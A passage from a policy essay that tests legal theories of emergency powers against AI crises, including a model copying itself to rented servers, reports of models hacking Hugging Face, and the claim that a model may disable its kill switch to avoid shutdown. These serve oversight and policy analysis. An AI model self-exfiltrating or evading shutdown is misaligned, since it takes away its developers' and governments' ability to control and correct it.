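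Dyzenhaus uses "black hole" for an area where a statute has removed legal control. He thinks a "grey hole" is worse, because it has some procedures, which are too weak to restrain anyone but enough to make the government's conduct look lawful. He argues against Gross that officials will come to expect indemnity, and that an act of indemnity is itself a law, so it brings the illegal act inside the legal system. Gross can reply that Dyzenhaus relies on judges to demand reasons from the government during a crisis, when they have usually deferred to it, and that this deference produces the grey holes Dyzenhaus fears.

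The weakest part of the extra-legal model is its reliance on officials to disclose that they broke the law. After September 11, the Bush administration ran a warrantless surveillance program and a secret interrogation program. Its lawyers wrote confidential opinions that both were legal, and the administration did not admit to breaking the law. The public learned of the surveillance from the *New York Times* in December 2005. Congress later gave immunity to the telephone companies that had assisted with it, and the Justice Department charged no one who had relied on the interrogation opinions. As long as officials can obtain secret opinions like these, breaking the law openly is riskier for them. The model needs a strict disclosure rule, and probably protection for whistleblowers, before its other steps can work.

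### Posner and Vermeule's case against legal limits

Posner and Vermeule think this whole debate overrates law. In their account, legislatures delegate because they cannot foresee a crisis, know less about it than the executive and take too long to act. Legislators who refuse also risk being blamed for the next disaster. Judges act even later, because someone must first bring a case. They lack the information to second-guess a president's assessment of a threat, and they may doubt that the president will obey them. They seldom have to say that they are deferring, because a standard such as "reasonable" can allow the government to do more in a crisis without being reworded.

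Their two main examples are September 11 and the financial crisis of 2008. Three days after the attacks, Congress broadly authorized military force, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The Supreme Court first ruled on the resulting detentions in June 2004. By the time it held in 2008 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay had a constitutional right to challenge their detention, the executive had already moved about 500 of the nearly 780 prisoners elsewhere by its own decision.

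In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG under a statute from the 1930s. The Treasury then sent Congress a three-page draft bill asking for $700 billion and barring courts from reviewing how it spent the money. Congress passed a longer version within two weeks. The Treasury had asked for the money to buy troubled mortgage assets, but it soon bought shares in banks instead. It also lent some of the money to carmakers after a bill to rescue them failed in the Senate.

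The episode does not fit the theory perfectly. The House voted down the first bill, 228 to 205, and the stock market fell sharply the same day. The version that passed released the money in instalments, created a special inspector general and allowed limited review by the courts. Congress did delegate power, but it could still bargain because the government badly needed its vote.

Posner and Vermeule argue that politics limits what presidents can do even when the law does not. A president has to win elections, keep a party together and persuade officials to cooperate, and an unpopular one can do little even with wide legal powers. They also think a rich country with an educated electorate is unlikely to slide into dictatorship, so they find the liberal fear of executive power exaggerated.

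Political limits create a problem for an honest president, because voters cannot tell whether a request for emergency powers comes from concern for the country or from ambition. If they suspect ambition, they may refuse powers that the country needs. Posner and Vermeule suggest that such a president can gain trust by accepting limits voluntarily. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, appointed Republicans to run the army and navy departments in 1940. A president can also promise to follow the advice of an independent commission, or give the press access to the government's deliberations. These steps work as signals because a president with something to hide would lose more by taking them. Ackerman's committees with opposition majorities serve a similar purpose, but his scheme makes them mandatory.

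### Pildes and Huq on law and politics

The law professor Richard Pildes replied in a review, *Law and the President* (2012), that Posner and Vermeule separate legal and political constraints that work together. Even a purely calculating president has reason to obey the law, because voters, legislators and the president's own staff treat lawbreaking as evidence that they cannot trust him. A clear statute or a court ruling also helps scattered opponents agree on when a president has gone too far. If Pildes is right, much of what Posner and Vermeule count as political constraint comes from the political damage presidents suffer when they act illegally.

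Aziz Huq, another reviewer of the book, argues that it understates how much Congress and the courts obstruct presidents, and that political checks depend on legal institutions. Elections, for example, restrain a president only if he cannot postpone them. Congress can also use its legal control of spending to obstruct a president's policy. When President Obama ordered the Guantánamo prison closed in 2009, Congress denied him the funds to move the prisoners to the United States, and the prison stayed open.

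Research on public opinion partly supports Pildes. The scholars interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive* found that Americans respond when a court strikes down executive action, regardless of partisanship. But Chilton and Versteeg's *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* presents data suggesting that independent courts do not make governments more likely to respect constitutional rights. One reason they give is that politicians retaliate against courts that obstruct them too often.

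### COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic put many governments through an emergency at the same time. *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2020) surveyed more than a hundred countries, recording the legal basis of each response, the oversight by courts and legislatures, and any resistance from regional or local governments. It found far more constraint than Posner and Vermeule's theory predicts. Courts checked whether governments had followed the procedure for invoking emergency powers, weighed restrictions against rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. A shorter account by Ginsburg and Versteeg, *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, adds that courts supervised decisions to postpone elections.

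Some courts ruled quickly. Kosovo's Constitutional Court struck down the government's restrictions on movement eight days after they began, but left them in force for another two weeks so that the country would not be without rules. Israel's Supreme Court took less than six weeks to decide that the security service could go on tracking the phones of infected people only if parliament passed a law authorizing it.

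Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This time is different?* draws a darker conclusion from the first wave. The amount of discretion a government would gain by declaring an emergency helped to predict whether it did so, but the severity of the epidemic did not. Both studies can be right, since governments can seek power and still meet resistance. A survey of whether courts and legislatures acted also cannot show how often they changed what a government did. *Expectations and Vietnam's responses during COVID-19* questions whether local resistance should count as a constraint at all, because local governments are executives too and can abuse their own powers.

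Ginsburg and Versteeg caution against generalizing from the pandemic. A pandemic develops slowly, the relevant information is spread across the country, and the national government needs local authorities to carry out its policy. These conditions strengthen institutions other than the national executive. Ginsburg and Versteeg expect the executive to be less constrained in a sudden security crisis, when information is secret and the response is centralized, so Posner and Vermeule's argument could still hold in the cases they care about most.

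### The US tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs, first over drug trafficking and then over trade deficits, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent in April. The U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorize tariffs, because the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

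The Supreme Court did not decide whether the emergencies were real, a question the government said no court could review. Only three of the six justices in the majority said that a president needs clear authorization from Congress to use so large a power, even under an emergency statute. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

Even so, the ruling counts against Posner and Vermeule. Majorities in both chambers of Congress had voted against one of the emergencies but could not end it, and the court still stopped the tariffs. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another statute within hours. That supports their view that a president can usually find another law to use. But the other statute caps tariffs at 15 percent and limits them to 150 days unless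 Congress extends them, so the switch still limited what the president could do. The case is a weaker test of how courts behave in an acute crisis, because the United States had run trade deficits for decades.

The trade court ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, less than four months after the first of them, but stays during the appeals let the government keep collecting until the Supreme Court's decision in February 2026. By then it had collected $166 billion. *US Refunds $100B in Voided Trump Tariffs* (2026) reports that the government had refunded about $100 billion by the end of July, after a trade judge urged it to move faster. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that lawyers for the importers asked in November for an order that would repay all eligible firms automatically. Importers can at least get their money back with interest,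 whereas no court can give people back the months they spent in detention.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

In early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules filled central Ottawa with trucks and blocked several border crossings. On February 14 the government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act for the first time since it passed in 1988. It banned certain assemblies and ordered banks to freeze protesters' accounts. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) recounts that by February 14 police had already cleared the busiest blocked crossing, the Ambassador Bridge, under an ordinary court injunction. About 500 vehicles remained in Ottawa, where the police chief had said there might be no "policing solution".

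The public inquiry that the act requires after every use concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard. But in January 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that it had not, and that the decision lacked "justification, transparency and intelligibility", a test close to Dyzenhaus's idea of legality. The Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in January 2026. In its summary, *2026 FCA 6*, the court says the government failed to show reasonable grounds for believing that a national emergency existed or that existing laws could not deal with the protests. It also found violations of free expression and of the right against unreasonable searches. Common-law courts have usually deferred to emergency declarations, as Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) notes.

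The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on October 22, 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The government accuses the lower courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (CP24, 2026, *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). The complaint has some force, since judges spent years examining a decision that ministers had to make in days. But a court can ask what the government knew at the time and whether that met the statute's definition, which is how the appeal court framed its question.

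None of these rulings limited the emergency, which lasted nine days. Parliament acted sooner, because the act requires both chambers to vote on a declaration. The House of Commons confirmed it by 185 votes to 151 on February 21, and the government revoked it two days later while the Senate was still debating. The police had cleared Ottawa by then, so the pending Senate vote may not have been why the government revoked it.

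| Measure | First ruling against it | Time taken | Was the measure still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo: limits on movement, March 2020 | March 2020 | 8 days | Yes, and it stayed in force for two more weeks |
| Israel: phone tracking, March 2020 | April 2020 | Under 6 weeks | Yes |
| United States: tariffs, February 2025 | May 2025 | Under 4 months | Yes, and collection continued for about nine months |
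| Canada: public order emergency, February 2022 | January 2024 | 23 months | No |

The courts in Kosovo, Israel and the United States decided a fairly narrow question, whether the government had legal authority for a type of measure. The Canadian courts had to reconstruct what ministers knew and decide whether it amounted to a national emergency, which takes much longer. Those courts also had less reason to hurry, because the powers had already lapsed. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they suggest that judges have a better chance of ruling in time under a statute with specific limits than under one that requires them to assess the danger. The drafters of such a statute also have to specify whether a measure stops as soon as a court rules against it or continues during the appeal.

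## Testing the models against three AI crises

None of the five works behind these models is about AI, and the latest came out in 2010. The conclusions below about how each model would work in an AI crisis are therefore inferences from its rules, not claims made in those works.

Two recent works address AI crises more directly. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argues that emergency powers have stayed within bounds mainly because emergencies were rare and ended. He expects AI to remove that limit by giving adversaries fast ways to attack, so that the threat never recedes. In his example, a foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid, the banks or the water supply. Within hours, the president invokes several emergency statutes, and AI systems start monitoring all network traffic. The crisis might pass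 in 48 hours, but the government never dismantles the surveillance, and the next emergency adds more.

This is a forecast based on a scenario, and part of it does not depend on AI, because the United States already had more than 40 continuing national emergencies when Rozenshtein spoke. He also cited the tariffs as a use of emergency power in a field where courts usually defer, but the Supreme Court struck them down four months later.

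Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what a government would have to be able to do in an AI crisis. They consider four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 government capabilities, such as cutting off a model's computing power, against a set of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios they rated 12 of the 13 indispensable, meaning that the response would fail if any one of them were missing. The researchers call the numbers illustrative. They assigned the ratings themselves, at most two for each capability, and the ratings for actions no state has ever taken are informed guesses.

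### An AI-enabled attack on a power grid

Suppose attackers use AI to find flaws in the systems that control a power grid, and black out several states for days. This is the closest of the three crises to the ones the theorists had in mind. The table gives the answers their models imply.

| Model | Who declares | On what evidence | First check | What counts as the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship | The legislature | Its own judgment of the danger | Before the powers begin | The legislature decides the crisis is over |
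| Neo-Roman model | The president, sometimes with another body's approval | The president's judgment | Immediate where approval is necessary, otherwise uncertain | The threat has gone and the old order is back |
| Legislative model | The legislature, by statute | Whatever the government shows it | The vote on the statute | Expiry or repeal |
| Ackerman's escalator | The president | An attack that has killed many civilians | A vote after one or two weeks | A renewal vote fails |
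| Extra-legal measures model | Nobody; an official breaks the law | The official's own, disclosed afterwards | Public judgment after disclosure | No fixed period |
| Posner and Vermeule | The president | The executive's information | Public opinion, then elections | The president stops, or loses support |

Ackerman's trigger fits this case well because nobody can fake a blackout, but two parts of it are still hard to apply. First, deaths in a blackout come slowly, from cold homes and failed medical equipment. Texas took until the end of 2021 to finish counting the 246 deaths it attributed to that February's winter storm and power cuts. A statute for this kind of crisis could avoid this difficulty by basing its trigger on the number of people without power after a set number of hours. Second, the public can see that the lights are off, but not whether an attacker is responsible or whether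 more attacks will follow. Legislators would still depend on the security services and the grid companies for that information.

The emergency powers would also need to change. Preventive detention achieves little if the attackers are abroad. A government would instead want to disconnect networks, ration electricity and direct repair crews. Ackerman's reassurance rationale still applies, since restoring electricity is the most convincing way to show that the government is back in control.

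Speed is the harder problem, because Ackerman's proposal lets the president act alone for a week. In another of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign military AI probes the eastern grid's control systems at 3:47 a.m. An American military AI detects the probe and classifies it as preparation for an attack. Within three minutes, it disrupts the foreign power's military networks under rules that officials approved in advance. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders from CNN later that day.

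No vote can restrain an operation that lasts three minutes. The only human decision was to approve the rules beforehand, so any check has to apply to those rules before a crisis. This reverses Schmitt's argument against rules written in advance, because at this speed nobody can decide on the spot and a government has only such rules to rely on.

A one-week limit is less of a problem when the crisis ends. If the danger passes in 48 hours, it is already over when legislators first vote, and they risk little by refusing to continue the powers. Rozenshtein suggests a limit of 30 or 60 days without renewal, though he doubts that any president would sign it. Either limit would end the legal powers but leave the monitoring equipment in place. To meet Rossiter's criterion that no measure be permanent in effect, a law could require the government to switch off the monitoring and delete the data, and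 provide for an inspector to confirm that it has.

### A model that has copied itself to rented computers

Suppose an unreleased model has copied itself to servers it rented from a cloud company. It has hurt nobody, and only its developer has noticed. Mengesha and colleagues use nearly the same example to ask who would detect the copy, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it.

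Several of the models offer no way to invoke emergency powers in this case. Ackerman's requires an attack and deaths. Article 16 of the French constitution requires a grave and immediate threat that has interrupted the normal working of public institutions. Under Rossiter's scheme or the legislative model, the legislature could grant powers, but it would first have to learn of the copy and then spend days or weeks on a bill while the AI made more copies.

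Under the extra-legal measures model, a minister who lacked legal authority could still order the cloud company to wipe the servers and explain the decision afterwards. The public would have to judge whether the minister had averted a disaster, even though no harm would be visible. Wiping the servers might also destroy the best evidence that the danger was real.

Posner and Vermeule's argument that the executive has better information also fails here, because the developer knows more than the executive does. The developer has the logs that would show how the model got out, and its staff understand what the model can do.

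Ackerman's objection to triggers based on secret assessments need not apply, though, because an outside inspector with access to the developer's logs and the cloud company's billing records could confirm that a model had copied itself. A statute could make self-copying the trigger without waiting for deaths or relying on a forecast. It would have to give the inspector that access before the crisis.

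### Reporting deadlines and OpenAI's pause

Governments have begun to require AI developers to report incidents, but the deadlines suit some crises better than others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Developers have 15 days to report other critical incidents, a deadline KQED reported while the bill was pending. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

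The blackout would fall under the shortest of these deadlines, but a copy that has harmed nobody might not, because the developer makes the first judgment of whether it poses an imminent risk to life. If the developer decides that the copy poses no such risk, it might not tell California for two weeks.

Companies can detect an incident much sooner than the law requires them to report it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused AI training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. A developer with such a system might know about an incident within an hour, days before it has to tell the government.

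No legislature or court could act as quickly as OpenAI did. But OpenAI itself decided that the problem was serious, chose the measures and set the conditions for resuming. Many workloads were to stay paused until it had migrated and upgraded the systems they ran on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Rossiter wanted to keep these roles apart. Combining them matters less when a company restricts only its own work than when the public relies on the pause for protection, because competition gives the company a reason to resume early.

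A developer's off switch also cannot shut down a copy running on somebody else's computers. The government would need the cloud company's cooperation, or a legal power to compel it, and the servers might be in another country. Mengesha and colleagues make the related point that reporting duties assume whoever receives the report can trace and contain the problem. China has gone further in planning for this. Zhang and colleagues note that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and that official guidelines cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. But they also find that China's measures for reducing catastrophic risk in advance remain underdeveloped.

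### Proposed shutdown powers

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed powers that would apply before the worst harm occurs. After the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), with the support of MPs from several parties. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms.

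| Proposal | Who decides | What they must establish | First outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security secretary | A listed incident has occurred, which may be a loss of control without harm | A federal appeals court, if the company asks |
| Amendment NC12 | A British minister | Reasonable grounds to believe AI contributed to a network breach that poses a catastrophic risk | A report to Parliament within seven days |
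| Anthropic's draft | A judge in Washington | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries | The judge decides before the block takes effect |

The AI Kill Switch Act handles the escaped copy best at the start. Its list of incidents includes a model gaining unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make it work), so the secretary could act at once. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

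After that the bill works less well. Orders go to companies that operate a large model, offer it to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a small cloud company that had unknowingly rented out the servers would probably not be covered. The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident, so the secretary might not know in time that an order was needed. According to Semafor, an advanced model may also copy itself or disable the switch to avoid a shutdown.

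Sobel's amendment would let a minister shut down a data centre where an escaped copy of an AI is running. But this power requires a breach of an important network, and the escaped copy might not have caused one yet. The shutdown could also cut off the data centre's other customers, including hospitals and banks.

Anthropic's draft separates the roles most clearly, since the government asks and a judge decides. Its three sources of risk are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. But a government lawyer would struggle to prove that a copy of a model that had done nothing posed an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

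Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and says the draft arguably makes a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic had called for legal authority to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would rewrite part of the draft after the criticism.

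The British government has proposed another way to act early. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the August 2026 proposals would let ministers ban technology suppliers from critical sectors "before a threat materialises", possibly in secret. Ackerman's actual-attack trigger is meant to stop governments from acting secretly on predictions.

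A defender of early shutdown powers can reply that Ackerman was guarding against mass detention. Turning off a model imprisons nobody, and the government can reverse the order and compensate the company. On this view, the smaller intrusion makes a lower threshold reasonable. The reply is persuasive when the target is an escaped copy that nobody has a right to run, but weaker when the order shuts down a service other people depend on.

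Defenders can also argue that legislators can define these powers in advance, which Tribe and Gudridge doubted of Ackerman's scheme. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives this some support. The capabilities that only the most extreme scenarios required were all ways of containing a threat by cutting off computing power, models, deployment or infrastructure. If a fuller study finds the same, legislators could keep the list of powers short even though they cannot foresee every danger.

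It remains unclear how an emergency over an escaped copy would end. Investigators could delete every copy they found and still not know whether another was sitting unused on a server abroad. Rossiter expects emergency powers to restore the earlier order, as do Ferejohn and Pasquino, but once a dangerous capability has spread there may be no earlier order to restore. Ackerman's rules would still end the emergency when a renewal vote failed. That may be the better result, because a danger that lasts for years calls for permanent legislation, which a legislature can debate and courts can review in the usual way. On the narrower question of when a data centre may reopen, Sobel's amendment requires operators first to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a report to Congress but sets no end date for an order.

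### A president who cites an AI threat to stay in power

Suppose a president cites secret evidence that hostile AI systems threaten the next election, postpones it, and replaces officials who might refuse his orders with AI systems that will carry them out. Rozenshtein warns that the president's own AI systems might soon judge whether there is an emergency.

Ackerman's trigger is most useful here because it requires an actual attack, and a secret warning is not one. Even after an attack, the escalator would force an early vote that a court could enforce. Rossiter would not let the president decide whether to declare an emergency. But both schemes assume that the people who run the prisons, the police and the army will stop obeying the president after a lost vote or an adverse court ruling.

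That assumption normally has some basis, because a president needs many people to carry out emergency measures, and Rozenshtein notes that career officials can delay orders, misinterpret them or quietly resist. He thinks AI could remove this obstacle. In early 2025 the Trump administration used Llama 2, a model from Meta, to sort federal employees' replies to an email that asked them to accept new terms or resign. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches and orders that checks every government memo against the president's wishes. Replacing the officials with AI would go a step further.

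Such a change would badly damage the extra-legal measures model. The model already works poorly when officials conceal their lawbreaking, and a government with fewer human officials has fewer potential whistleblowers. The change would also remove one of the main political limits that Posner and Vermeule rely on, the need to persuade officials to cooperate, and perhaps public opinion as well. In a scenario set in 2027, Rozenshtein describes a government system that responds to a scandal by sending each voter a different AI-written account of it, while social media companies bury news of the court rulings. Voters could not punish abuses that these methods hid from them. The scenario assumes that the companies comply and that the opposition cannot use AI to reply, and neither is certain.

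Private companies may provide some of the missing resistance. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge found the designation unlawful and wrote that "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The judge suspended the ruling for seven days to let the government appeal. Both the company and the court acted as checks, but neither would be enough alone. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not have stopped the administration from using Llama, because anyone can download it.

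The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues is less useful here than in the case of an escaped copy, because they rate each capability by considering what a good-faith government would do with it, and here the government is the threat.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also give such a president an opportunity. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it a catch that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The Act's definition of loss of control adds to the risk because it covers any model that pursues a goal its developer did not intend. A hostile secretary could probably find an example in ordinary malfunctions and shut down a service that the president's opponents relied on. Narrowing the definition would reduce that risk, but would also make it harder to act against an escaped copy before it did harm. A better safeguard might be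 to let an order take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless a court confirmed it. This would hinder the government little in a real loss of control, where the first hours matter most, and would prevent a president from keeping a rival's service offline without a court's approval.
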